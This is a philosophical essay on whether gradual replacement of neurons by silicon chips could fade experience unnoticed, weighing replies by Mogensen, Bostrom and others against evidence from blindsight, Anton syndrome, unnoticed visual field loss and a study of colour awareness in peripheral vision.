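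The best argument for borderline cases is that conscious animals develop and evolve gradually. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, says there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems, or consciousness is vague. Few people accept either of the first two. A sharp line might mean that one species of toad is conscious while a nearly identical species is not. Most scientific theories also base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information is available across the brain or how flexibly an animal learns. Schwitzgebel adds that people's responses and brain activity sometimes fall between the usual conscious and nonconscious patterns.

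He also has an explanation for why borderline cases seem inconceivable. According to his earlier blog post, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), people try to imagine what such a state would be like, but anything they succeed in imagining is a definite experience. The task is impossible, so failing at it is no evidence against borderline cases. This removes one reason for rejecting them, though it doesn't make the state at step 50 any easier to understand.

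Mogensen argues that opponents of the biological view can't just assume that consciousness is sharp. Everyone agrees that what counts as brain activity is vague, so anyone who identifies consciousness with a kind of brain activity already has a reason to think consciousness is vague. He is right that the assumption comes close to begging the question. The intuition about the light may still count for something, but it counts equally against functionalists who think consciousness emerged gradually as brains became more complex.

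### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Philosophers called epistemicists think that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can find. On their view, a single grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap. If they are right, one of the 20 cut-offs is correct, and replacing one particular neuron takes Joe from a vivid experience to none.

Mogensen thinks epistemicists can accept this without embarrassment. He imagines writing repeatedly in pencil that someone called Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing a little less hard each time until he leaves no sentence on the paper. The writing gets fainter, but every sentence, including the last, describes the socks as bright yellow. After that there is no description of them at all.

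Experiences also represent things. Joe's experience represents a bright yellow uniform, and the brain activity that carries this content might degrade as more chips are added. But the content could stay the same until there was nothing left to carry it. In that case, Joe's experience would stay vivid and then suddenly disappear.

Mogensen also explains why Joe wouldn't notice the degradation. When someone tries to examine her experience of a blue sky, she ends up attending to the blue of the sky. Mogensen assumes only that it is rare or difficult to attend to anything in an experience except what it represents, though some philosophers conclude that it is impossible. As long as Joe is conscious, his experience represents the uniforms as bright, and he is right to say so. He is therefore unlikely to notice a change in whatever carries that content.

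Even someone who accepts Simon's conclusion may be able to give this second answer. Mogensen suggests that an epistemicist could treat "brain activity" as vague and "conscious" as precise, with the hidden boundary of "brain activity" falling exactly where consciousness ends.

The analogy helps epistemicists more than it helps Chalmers's other opponents. When the last sentence disappears from the page, the graphite doesn't change abruptly. The marks are only slightly fainter, and the word "sentence" no longer applies to them. If experience is a kind of brain activity, Joe's loss is similar and requires no discontinuity in the laws of nature. But if experience is something further that the brain gives rise to, then a whole basketball game disappears from Joe's experience because of one neuron, and nothing comparable happens on the page.

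### A model of sudden loss

Sebastián and Martínez defend sudden loss differently. In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024), they argue that philosophers are too quick to assume that abrupt changes must have abrupt causes. A system often spends most of its time near certain stable values, and a tiny change in conditions can abruptly eliminate one of them. In their equation for vividness, this happens when L, which tracks the number of active neurons, falls below −1/4.

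Vividness must still fall continuously from about 0.71 to zero. Mogensen adds that we cannot tell from the equation how fast it falls, because the equation's unit of time could be a second or a year.

The rate of fading makes the problem worse. If L were −0.35, vividness would start to fall from 0.71 at about 0.07 per unit of time. But replacing one more neuron would take L only slightly past the threshold. If L were −0.2501, vividness would start to fall at about 0.00007 per unit, a thousand times more slowly. Joe would then spend a long time with faded experience while insisting that nothing had changed.

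A defender of the model could say that a person is conscious only while the vividness of his experience is stable, since stability can end abruptly. Mogensen replies that anyone whose experience has vividness above zero is conscious, whether or not that vividness is stable. The handwriting analogy avoids this difficulty because it doesn't treat vividness as a quantity that has to fall to zero.

### Less experience of the same kind

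In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) proposes that Joe's experience could decrease in quantity without getting duller. He first argues that two brains in the same painful state have two pains, not one. Otherwise, copying a suffering brain would add no suffering, and torturing someone might be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere.

Bostrom then asks whether the number of experiences must be a whole number. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines one with unreliable parts. Each part follows its rule with a probability of, say, 99%, but on one lucky run every part gives the right output. He then imagines the parts becoming less and less reliable until their outputs are random. At that point the computer isn't running the program, even if by luck it goes through the same states. Bostrom thinks it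 implausible that all the experience would vanish at some exact level of unreliability. The experience also can't disappear part by part, because every part is equally unreliable. He concludes that a computer with unreliable parts might have, for example, 0.85 of an experience.

If someone had 0.3 of a pain, it would feel like a whole one. There would be less pain in the sense that there is less when one person has it than when two people do. Similarly, Joe's red could stay just as bright while the quantity of his experience fell, so he would have nothing to notice.

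Mogensen objects that this doesn't tell us what happens at the end of the series. If a reduction in quantity always preserves the character of an experience, Robot still has the experience. If it preserves the character until the final step, the experience disappears suddenly.

Bostrom could reply that the final loss would be tiny, since losing 0.01 of an experience at the last replacement is a much smaller change for Joe than losing a whole one. The more serious difficulty is that Bostrom gives no reason why the chips would reduce the quantity of experience. His fractions come from unreliable parts, and Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace. Bostrom claims only to have undermined Chalmers's argument, and he says that the principle behind it might still be true.

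He also considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer is running the program. The fractions would then be a more precise way to describe cases that our ordinary idea of a mind doesn't settle. This is close to Mogensen's first answer, though Mogensen treats his degrees as degrees of truth, not amounts of experience.

### Why Joe would not hear without seeing

So far, all of these proposals leave out which neurons the surgeons replace first. If they start with all the visual neurons, the result does not seem vague. On the biological view, Joe must hear the crowd and see nothing. Chalmers's argument would then work after all.

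Bostrom's proposal doesn't obviously avoid this. He allows that part of a stream of experience could exist in duplicate while the rest did not, so the quantity of Joe's visual experience could presumably fall to zero without affecting his hearing.

Mogensen avoids it by appealing to holism. At any moment a person has a total experience, which for Joe includes seeing the red uniforms, hearing the crowd and feeling his headache. Phenomenal holism is the view that each of these experiences is conscious only because it belongs to some total experience. Mogensen compares an experience to a sound wave, which can pass from air into water but is always a disturbance in some medium. Similarly, a headache can continue while everything else in a person's experience changes, but it must always be part of some total experience.

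Mogensen then adds two identities that a defender of the biological view would naturally accept. The first is that a total experience is a pattern of brain activity that connects many groups of neurons. The second is that the experience's parts are the parts of that pattern. It follows that the activity of Joe's auditory neurons is an experience only if it belongs to a larger pattern that is also brain activity. Mogensen calls this neural holism.

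After the surgeons replace Joe's visual neurons, his auditory neurons still belong to the same larger pattern, which now runs partly through silicon. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has his entire original experience, including sight. If it doesn't, he has no experience. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has the original experience or none. He does not hear without seeing in any of these cases.

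On Mogensen's view, a silicon part can contribute to experience if enough of the surrounding brain is neural. Suppose the surgeons replace Joe's visual neurons in the first 30 of the 100 steps. At step 30 the pattern still clearly counts as brain activity, so Joe clearly sees, although his visual system contains no neurons. Zuboff's man, who has lost only half of his visual cortex, would also see normally on both sides. Mogensen's view therefore has the same implication as Zuboff's for that man, although it is not functionalist.

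People who hold the biological view because they doubt that silicon could contribute anything to experience may not like this. But they can still say that Robot has no experience, the claim Chalmers set out to refute.

Mogensen says that under neural holism, people with damage to the visual cortex can still hear, because their brains form a complete pattern that carries no visual information, and everything in that pattern is neural. In Joe, however, visual information still contributes to the pattern through the chips.

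This distinction has a strange consequence. Suppose visual neurons made up half of Joe's brain, so that replacing them with chips left it indeterminate whether he was conscious. If a surgeon then switched off the chips, Joe would be blind, but the remaining pattern would be entirely neural, so he would definitely hear the crowd and feel his headache. Switching off parts that supposedly can't support experience by themselves would have settled whether he was in pain, even though his pain neurons had been working throughout. A holist can consistently answer that the surgeon changed the whole to which the pain belonged. But this answer makes a person's headache depend on what his visual system is made of, which some people will find almost as hard to believe as a partial zombie.

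### Whether the visual areas could work alone

Phenomenal holism has some independent support because it explains why a person's experiences at one moment belong together. When someone watches a game, for example, the noise and the colours are parts of one experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, call this a "top-down" account of unity and trace it to Tim Bayne and Chalmers. But separate experiences might instead belong together because of some relation between them, in which case they wouldn't depend on a larger whole to be conscious.

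Some theories in neuroscience also support holism. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is widely available across the brain. Mogensen quotes the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who describes the activity behind conscious experience as "a coherent brain-scale assembly". Dehaene doesn't hold the biological view, since he sees no reason why a simulation of the right architecture would not be conscious. Mogensen borrows only the idea that experience involves activity across the brain.

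The neuroscientist Victor Lamme disagrees. He thinks visual experience requires only recurrent processing, in which signals travel back and forth within limited regions at the back of the brain. If he is right, experience in the other senses may likewise depend only on limited regions of its own. Replacing the visual neurons could then remove visual experience and leave auditory experience unchanged, so Mogensen's answer would fail. Lamme's theory remains controversial, and Mogensen claims only that a theory involving the whole brain is reasonable on current evidence.

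Mogensen argues that Lamme's theory would also create a problem for Chalmers. If local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, some of that experience may never reach the systems a person uses to think and report. People with healthy brains might then have experiences they can't judge accurately, contrary to the regularity Chalmers relies on. So if holism is true, Joe need not be a partial zombie, and if it is false because local theories are true, Chalmers has less reason to say that Joe could not exist. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some reservations, so Mogensen's answer is especially awkward for him.

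The argument from local theories is weaker than the argument from holism. Local theories suggest that people could have visual experiences without being able to report them, whereas Joe would report visual experience in detail and have none. Neither evidence that people miss some of their experiences nor Shiller's arguments for hidden qualia show that people could attentively describe experiences they lack. Local theories do separate experience from the processes that produce reports, which makes Joe's mistake easier to explain, but they don't provide an example of it.

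Critics can also reject holism without accepting a local theory. Mogensen mentions the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, who argues that global workspace theory is compatible with experiences being built up from smaller ones. If Lee is right, brain-wide activity could be necessary for experience without making each part depend on the whole in the way neural holism requires. Mogensen thinks his version of holism is weak enough to survive Lee's objections, but he doesn't argue for this in detail. He also accepts that holism is easier to resist than vagueness, because opponents can deny holism without assuming the biological view is false.

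## Blindsight and what its patients report

Blindsight, in which people respond accurately to things they say they cannot see, results from damage to the primary visual cortex, the area where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Damage on one side usually leaves a person reporting blindness in the opposite half of the visual field. But some signals take other routes. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who introduced the term "blindsight", notes in *Blindsight revisited* (1996) that the eye sends fibres to ten different places in the brain, and that the routes bypassing the primary visual cortex contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. He found that only a minority of people with this kind of damage have blindsight.

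The most studied patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a road accident at the age of eight. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips quotes him as saying "I've lost all the vision to my right" and recalling that he used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. If Zuboff's man with the device had a problem, it would be on the same side, but GY has no device and knows that something is wrong.

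### What GY can do

If an experimenter flashes a light on GY's right and asks whether he saw anything, he usually says no. In a forced-choice test, he has to pick an answer anyway. In one test from 1997, a black circle flashed during either the first or the second of two short intervals, and GY had to say which. Someone guessing would be right half the time. When GY knew where the circle would appear, he was right on 98% of trials at one place in his blind field and 97% at another. He also reported being aware of the circle on more than 60% of those trials, so these high scores don't clearly show vision without awareness.

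To separate the two, Weiskrantz and his colleagues gave GY four keys, two for saying which way a spot had moved and two for saying whether he had had any experience of it, however slight. When the spot had less contrast with the background or moved slowly, GY reported awareness much less often but still judged the direction well. However, according to *Area V5*, a review of research on a part of the brain that responds to motion, other researchers found that GY could not discriminate slow movements and was not aware of them.

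Navindra Persaud and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two sides of GY's visual field in 2011. They weakened the stimuli on his left until he did equally well on both sides. Michel and Lau report in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that GY said he was aware of the stimulus on 43% of trials on the left and only 3% on the right.

### What he is missing

These results can make GY sound more capable than he is. His sensitivity to contrast on the right is about a hundredth of normal. He says that he is sometimes aware of a motion that has "no shape, no color, no depth". His apparent ability to tell colours apart may depend on noticing a change. In one experiment, he distinguished red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time when he opened his eyes after the colour had appeared on the screen.

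An earlier patient, DB, could tell an X from an O. Phillips reports that Weiskrantz later found that DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. Weiskrantz concluded that DB was responding to the orientation of lines and could not see shapes.

GY also has trouble telling his good guesses from his bad ones. When Persaud and colleagues let him bet on his answers, he placed high bets as often for his blind side as for his sighted side. He had learned that he generally did well, but his bets on the blind side were a poorer guide to whether a particular answer was right.

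Philosophers often add that blindsight patients don't use their remaining vision unless someone prompts them. In the usual example, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Phillips thinks the example is fanciful, because a patient who can't see shapes would not recognize a glass. Most patients also have good vision on the other side, so they have little reason to rely on the blind one. TN, who was blind on both sides, walked down a corridor unaided and avoided the obstacles in it.

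*Phenomenal consciousness* describes a monkey called Helen, who seemed completely blind for a year after Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex. Then a student began to play with her and offer her treats. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. Patients with blindsight may therefore fail to use it spontaneously partly because they have had little practice or need.

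The man with the device reads a page from edge to edge without thinking about it. Nobody has reported a blindsight patient who can do anything close to this on the blind side.

### Whether blindsight is unconscious

Most researchers take GY's results to show that people can make deliberate visual judgements without visual experience. Phillips thinks instead that blindsight patients have some conscious vision, though it is very poor, and that they say they see nothing because they are cautious about what they count as seeing.

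His argument uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from her criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell a stimulus from background noise. The criterion, written c, is how strong a signal has to be before she says "yes". An unbiased person has a criterion of 0, and a more cautious person has a higher one. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was about 1.87 when he had to say yes or no, but close to 0 when he had to choose between two intervals.

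A difference of this size can produce something that looks very like blindsight. Suppose GY's sensitivity is 1. On the standard model, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the two tests would give these results:

- Chance of saying "yes" to a stimulus: Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(0.5 − 1.87) ≈ 0.09
- Chance of choosing the right interval: Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76

He would deny seeing nine stimuli out of ten, yet choose correctly three times out of four. A single signal would explain both results. The model doesn't show whether that signal is conscious. But Phillips thinks that if the model can explain the results without a separate, unconscious kind of vision, we should prefer it as the simpler explanation.

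Phillips also has evidence that patients' answers depend on the wording of the question. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright light at various places in GY's blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly pressed it, except for lights near the centre of his vision. When they told him instead to press it if he was "aware of" something, he responded to the same lights across large parts of the blind field. GY has also described moving stimuli as "black on black", like a mouse under a blanket, and once said that his awareness score should be "minus one or minus two". Phillips points out that unawareness has no degrees, so some of what GY calls unawareness is probably very dim awareness.

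A patient who can answer only "seen" or "guessed" may call a weak experience a guess, so researchers have tried offering more answers. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested SL, a woman who had lost her left primary visual cortex. In one experiment she said after each trial whether she had seen the stimulus or guessed. In another she rated her experience on a four-level scale. According to Phillips, many of the trials she would have called guesses turned out to involve weak experience, and she did no better than chance when she reported no experience at all.

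Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau think this gives a misleading picture of SL. She performed at chance in four of the five tasks but reported awareness more than half the time, so her awareness was often unrelated to the feature she had to judge. They make the same point about GY's responses when he was asked what he was "aware of". He may have learned to tell that something had appeared, for example from his own eye movements, without any experience of what it was. He couldn't judge which way a line was tilted from a vague sense that something was there.

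Michel and Lau put more weight on the experiment with matched performance. In the same session, GY did equally well on both sides of his visual field and was equally willing to bet. General caution, boredom or a wish to please the experimenters would not explain why he reported awareness so much less often on the right. Phillips thinks such motives matter, because laboratories have flown GY around the world as a man who can see without awareness. But his main answer is that equal scores don't imply similar vision. A colour-blind driver can tell whether to stop from the position of the lit lamp in a traffic light, and will be right as often as anyone else. If GY's experience on the right is equally useful but very unlike ordinary seeing, he might well be reluctant to call it awareness.

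This answer is reasonable, but it becomes less convincing the more differences in reports it has to explain. Michel and Lau note that GY's reports also change within his blind field when experimenters alter the contrast or move the stimulus, even when his performance hardly changes. Phillips would have to say that the character of GY's experience changes each time in a way that affects his willingness to report it. Michel and Lau also ask why GY did not learn to monitor this unusual experience better over decades of testing.

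In theory, a person's sensitivity in a forced-choice test should be √2 times their sensitivity in a yes-or-no test. Azzopardi and Cowey found this ratio for moving stimuli in GY's blind field, but for stationary stimuli his yes-or-no sensitivity was lower than predicted. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) also found unusually low yes-or-no sensitivity in two monkeys with damage on one side of the brain. Sensitivity measures are meant to remove the effect of caution, so these results suggest that some information helps a subject choose between options but not detect that something is there.

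Phillips replies that GY's criterion may vary from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it is. Azzopardi and Cowey had suggested this themselves. Michel and Lau accept that this may be true but ask why the criterion would vary only for stationary stimuli. Perhaps GY has no experience of these stimuli, so he has nothing to guide him when he decides whether to say yes.

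They also distinguish two kinds of criterion. A response criterion determines when a person says she sees something, and a perceptual criterion determines how strong a signal must be before she experiences anything. For example, the neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people don't keep glimpsing faint elephants. Brain damage might raise a patient's perceptual criterion, and she would then say she saw nothing because she experienced nothing. Her answers alone would not distinguish her from someone who has weak experiences but is cautious about reporting them.

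Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that blindsight often seems to disappear when researchers use graded scales, but does not deny that blindsight is possible. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* describes eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. All reported some vision or other sensation in the blind field, though four did so on fewer than 10% of trials. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), Schwitzgebel questions whether researchers should always try to match performance when comparing conscious and unconscious vision. If being conscious partly consists in having a strong signal, matching performance would be like comparing tall and short people whose bones are the same length. Michel and Lau cite blindsight as evidence that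 consciousness and signal strength can vary independently, but Schwitzgebel thinks this answer is too simple.

It now seems unlikely that most blindsight patients have no awareness at all on the blind side. Michel and Lau themselves say that a complete absence of awareness is hard to establish. They may still be right that any remaining awareness does not explain how well the patients perform.

### A man who named colours he said he could not see

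In a 2013 case report, the Swiss neurologists Antonio Carota and Pasquale Calabrese called one of their patients an "achromatic 'philosophical zombie'". Neuroskeptic, in *The Colorful Case of the Philosophical Zombie?*, describes him as a 48-year-old man whose brain haemorrhage damaged the area where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. He said that his vision was now completely colourless but otherwise normal, a condition called cerebral achromatopsia. The neurologists showed him hundreds of circles in 12 basic colours. He named most of them correctly, while random guessing would have been right less than a tenth of the time.

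The result is more striking than a choice between two colours. GY might tell red from blue because one stands out more when it appears, but it is hard to see how such a cue could let someone pick the right one of 12 names. The man's brain must have been using quite detailed information about colour.

He may still have had some experience of colour. If his colours had become extremely pale, he might have called the world colourless by comparison with how it used to look, and Phillips's explanation of GY would then apply to him too. Naming the circles' colours can't distinguish this from a complete loss. A single case can show that it is possible to name colours accurately while sincerely denying that one sees them, but not how often this happens or which part of the damage caused it.

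He was not a partial zombie either. As Neuroskeptic observes, he said that he couldn't see colours, so he did not always behave as if he could. A partial zombie who had lost the experience of colour would name the colours of the circles just as well, but would also talk as if he saw them.

### Block's superblindsight

Real patients guess only when someone asks them to, and what they can guess is very limited. Block imagined a patient with "superblindsight", who trains himself to guess what is in his blind field without being prompted. His guesses are right, so he learns to trust them, and eventually the information just comes to him. When someone holds up a card marked with an X on his blind side, he finds himself thinking that there is an X there, much as the answer to an easy question comes to mind.

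He can now act on the information, reason with it and tell others about it. In Block's terms, he has access consciousness of the X but no phenomenal consciousness of it. He still knows that he doesn't see it. An X on his sighted side looks a certain way to him, and his thought about it is a response to how it looks. On his blind side, he has only the thought. If asked to compare the two, he would say at once that they were different.

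Block did not claim that such people exist. Helen may have come closest, since she used her remaining vision without prompting, but she couldn't tell anyone whether things looked like anything to her. Weiskrantz describes a study in which Cowey and Stoerig found a way to ask monkeys something similar. The monkeys, which had damage on one side, could locate lights in the blind field. They had also learned to press a separate panel when there was no light, and they pressed it when a light appeared in the blind field. This suggests that the lights did not look like lights to them, though Phillips could say that a monkey can also be cautious about what it counts as a light.

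Superblindsight is easy to accept partly because the patient knows so little. If his spontaneous thoughts covered the exact shade, size and position of everything on his right, and kept up with each movement, some people would doubt that he lacked sight. But even this patient would not be a partial zombie so long as he said that he didn't see. To be one, he would also need something in his brain to make him believe that all this information came with visual experience, as it does on his left.

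*Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, a post on the Brains Blog, suggests why that last step matters. According to the post, perceptual experience gives people reason to believe things about the world and about their own experience. A superblindsight patient's thoughts about the X may be reliable, but he has no experience that would give him reason to believe he sees it, and he doesn't believe he does. If the man with the device has no experience on his right, he lacks that reason too, but he still believes he sees there.

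### Whether a loss of experience shows up in belief

Blindsight patients are the reverse of partial zombies, because they say that they lack an experience. On the usual interpretation they are right, which seems to support Chalmers. GY is rational and attentive, and he has noticed that he lost a large part of his visual experience. If a loss this large always changed what people believe, the man with the device would notice one too.

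Phillips's interpretation supports Chalmers less clearly. If GY has weak visual experiences and sincerely believes that he has none, then a rational person is wrong about his own present experience, though his error is the opposite of a partial zombie's. That would be a reason to trust introspection less. But GY may instead know that something faint is there and not count it as seeing, because he uses the word "see" more strictly than Phillips does. This explanation fits the way his answers change with the instructions better than a false belief does, and it would leave Chalmers's claim intact.

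We can't infer from either interpretation what would happen after a replacement. GY's injury changed the signals that reach the rest of his brain, so the parts that form beliefs no longer receive the detailed information he would need to judge that a red card was on his right. This alone would lead him to say that he sees nothing there, whatever he was experiencing. Blindsight therefore can't help us decide between Chalmers's view and the biological view, since the patient loses much of the function too.

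Blindsight gives defenders of the biological view some encouragement, because it suggests that a brain can do more with visual information than its owner's reported experience would indicate. But it does not show that a brain could do everything involved in normal sight without the experience. Functionalists never claimed that partial visual function was enough for normal sight.

Doctors diagnose blindsight when a patient says he can't see something and then responds to it correctly. They would have no reason to diagnose a partial zombie, who would report no loss, with anything. So the fact that every known blindsight patient reports a loss is weak evidence that every loss of experience gets reported.

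## People who do not notice what they cannot see

People with blindsight say that they have lost part of their vision. Other people with damaged vision say that nothing has changed, and a few who are completely blind insist that they can see. Neurologists call this unawareness of one's own deficit anosognosia. McGlynn and Schacter (1989) report in *Unawareness of Deficits in Neuropsychological Syndromes* that it affects a significant number of patients with brain damage, including some with deficits in language, memory, perception or movement. The argument from replacement assumes that it is hard to be wrong about one's own present experience. If people can be blind and sincerely believe that they see, such mistakes may be easier to make than the argument assumes.

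### Blind patients who say that they can see

*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who went blind when strokes damaged both of her occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex. She walked into objects, denied that she had lost any sight, and invented descriptions of what was around her. Neurologists call such inventions confabulation because the patient does not intend to deceive.

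Ferreira, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, report a similar case. A 61-year-old man who had already had three brain haemorrhages had another at the back of the right side of his brain. The back of the left side already had old damage. His pupils still reacted to light, but he could recognize objects only by touch. After surgeons removed part of the blood clot, he said he could see. But he didn't blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes, and he incorrectly described the objects that doctors showed him.

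Some patients make excuses for such mistakes or put themselves in danger to prove that they can see, according to *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*. Its patient was a 57-year-old man who had two strokes, five years apart. The first damaged both occipital lobes and left him able to perceive only light, but he did not deny the loss. After the second he lost his sight again, and this time he had Anton syndrome. So losing nearly all sight does not by itself cause the denial. The report attributes the denial to damage in the visual association cortex, which processes signals from the primary visual cortex. Maddula and colleagues likewise say that the syndrome involves damage beyond the occipital lobes.

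Neurologists disagree about how the false belief arises. Gabriel Anton, after whom the syndrome is named, thought that the damage disconnected the visual areas from the speech areas. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* explains that on this view, the speech areas still work but receive no visual input, so they produce a made-up answer. This doesn't explain why the answer describes a room. Speech areas with no visual input could just as well produce "I can't see anything", which is what most people who are blind from brain damage say.

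Another explanation is that the patient has lost the ability to monitor her own performance. *The neurological implications of metacognition* describes a model in which the brain normally compares what a person meant to do with what she did. If damage stops the comparison, she doesn't notice her failures, and she may also find the truth too distressing to accept. The model fits paralysis best, because an intended movement is obviously different from an arm that stayed still. In a blind patient, the brain would presumably compare what she expects to see with the signals that arrive.

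Patients may also be mistaking imagery for sight. People who lose their vision sometimes have vivid visual hallucinations, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. The patient in the report on bilateral strokes may have had it, because staff noticed that he sometimes became agitated and talked to himself.

Which explanation is right matters for the debate about partial zombies. If a blind woman hallucinates a room and says she sees one, she is right that she has visual experience and wrong only about its source. But if her speech areas are producing a made-up answer, or she has received no signal that her sight is gone, she may have no visual experience and still believe that she does. Her doctors can't easily find out, because their main evidence about her experience is what she says. Anton syndrome is therefore a probable but not certain case of people being wrong about having visual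 experience.

Philosophers could also describe the mistake in a way that leaves introspection infallible. Disjunctivists hold that seeing a lemon and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, even if the person can't tell which she is having. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, considers a similar theory of introspection in the light of zombies and Anton syndrome. On such a theory, a sighted woman introspects when she judges that she sees a red card, while a blind patient who makes the same judgement is doing something else that he can't tell apart from introspection. But this doesn't help the argument from replacement, because the man with the device may also be doing something other than introspecting when he judges that his right side looks normal.

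### Half-blind patients who have not found out

Zuboff's man would be blind on one side only, if he were blind at all. Strokes often cause this kind of loss, and it is fairly common for patients to be unaware of it, a condition called *anosognosia*. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a review, found three studies that measured how common this is. Celesia and colleagues reported that 62% of their patients were unaware of the loss, while Baier and colleagues reported 19%. Rowe and colleagues found that 16% of 479 patients with visual field loss did not complain of it.

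The last figure, about 77 people, needs some care because a patient can notice a loss without complaining about it. About 51 of them (10.6% of the 479) had no visual complaint. The other 26 or so had noticed that something was wrong with their sight but did not describe it as a missing part of the visual field.

Most of these patients do not seem confused. Celesia and colleagues thought that patients were usually unaware of their loss simply because they had not discovered it. In some patients, the cause was severe neglect (a tendency to ignore one side of space), general cognitive impairment or a combination of factors.

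Sane people can fail to discover a loss this large because the missing half of the visual field does not look black or like anything else. Patients have to infer the loss from its effects, such as bumping into a door frame or missing the beginning of every line of print. People also move their eyes constantly, so an object on the blind side soon comes into view, and someone resting in a hospital bed may have few accidents to learn from.

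A patient who has not discovered the loss may not be mistaken about his experience in the relevant sense. He says his sight is normal because he assumes it is still as it was before the stroke. If a doctor asked him to look at her nose and say whether he could see both her ears, he would probably realize that he could not. The man with the device would pass the same test and go on believing that he sees both ears.

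*The “Altitudinal Anton’s Syndrome”* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient who denied his sight loss more stubbornly. A stroke had destroyed the upper half of the 69-year-old man's visual field, and he argued with anyone who told him that his vision was impaired, although he could still see in the lower half. Two of the four researchers also described the man who named colours he said he could not see.

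He is the closest real case to Zuboff's man, because he had ordinary visual experience in one half of his visual field to compare with whatever he had in the other. That comparison, on which Zuboff relies, did not convince him that anything was missing.

Carota and colleagues also found that signals from the blind upper half still affected his brain. He made no deliberate response to anything there, but he reacted faster to a stimulus in the lower half if an identical one had appeared in the upper half. They suggest that a person may deny being blind on both sides only if some unconscious visual processing survives and the right hemisphere is damaged. If so, visual signals that produce no experience may help make a person believe he sees. The device in Zuboff's case sends far more of these signals, which gives defenders of partial zombies some support.

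However, this is only one patient, and his attention was not normal. When stimuli appeared on both sides at once, he missed the one on the left. He also could not deliberately use anything in the upper half, so he had much less basis for his confidence than the man with the device would have.

### Gaps that people without brain damage miss

Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, about five degrees wide, because there are no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the eye. At arm's length, it is large enough to hide a plum. When both eyes are open, each covers the other's blind spot, but people don't notice the gap with one eye shut either. They can find it by closing the left eye, looking straight at a mark on a table and sliding a coin to the right until it disappears. They then see more table where the coin is.

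It is unclear what mistake, if any, people make about their experience here. If the brain fills in the gap with the look of the table, they have the experience they think they have, even though the eye is not responding to anything there. If the brain merely fails to register a gap, they make a real but small mistake, because they would say they had experience in a place where they have none.

Eye disease can create much larger gaps. Glaucoma damages the nerve fibres that carry signals from the eye, and it usually affects the edges of the visual field most. *Assessment of patient perception of glaucomatous visual field loss* reports that Crabb and colleagues found that patients more often chose words such as "missing" and "blur" than "black", although drawings for the public often show the loss as a black tunnel. Some patients did not know that they had lost anything. *Impact of glaucoma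 on the spatial frequency processing of scenes* notes, however, that some patients have trouble in daily life when the standard examination still shows only a slight loss.

Retinitis pigmentosa is an inherited disease that usually destroys the retina from the edges inwards. *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, a paper on why people rarely notice blind patches, mentions three patients with the disease who could see only a central disc 5, 10 or 20 degrees across. All three drove regularly and denied that their visual field was restricted. One, a travelling salesman, reported four minor collisions in the previous year.

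No one reports anything wrong with these patients' brains, so their denial is hard to blame on damage to the way they form beliefs. But the paper mentions them only briefly. They wanted to drive, which gave them a reason to think well of their sight, and they may have taken the question to be about what they could see by looking around. Someone with a small field of vision who can look over a whole street bit by bit may reasonably say that he can see the street.

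### Colour that disappears from the edge of a scene

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested healthy people under more controlled conditions. The 160 adults explored filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street dance, in virtual reality headsets that tracked their gaze. Each person watched five scenes for 20 seconds each, with no task except to look around naturally.

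The last scene began in full colour. After seven seconds, the computer gradually removed the colour from everything except a circle around the point where the person was looking. This took five seconds, and the outer area then stayed grey for eight seconds. The circle moved with the person's gaze. Only its central four degrees kept their full colour, and the rest faded gradually towards grey at the boundary.

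The experimenters then asked four increasingly specific questions, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether the colours had been different. They counted a person as unaware only if he answered no to all four and confirmed, after seeing the effect again, that he had missed it the first time. There were 40 people in each group:

| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice | Share of the group |
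|---|---|---|
| 10° | 12 | 30% |
| 17.5° | 20 | 50% |
| 25° | 26 | 65% |
| 32.5° | 33 | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10 degrees covers less than 5% of the visual field in ordinary viewing. So nearly a third of the people in that group failed to notice that almost everything around them had turned grey. When the experimenters switched the colour on and off and told people where to attend, everyone could see the difference and was astonished to have missed it.

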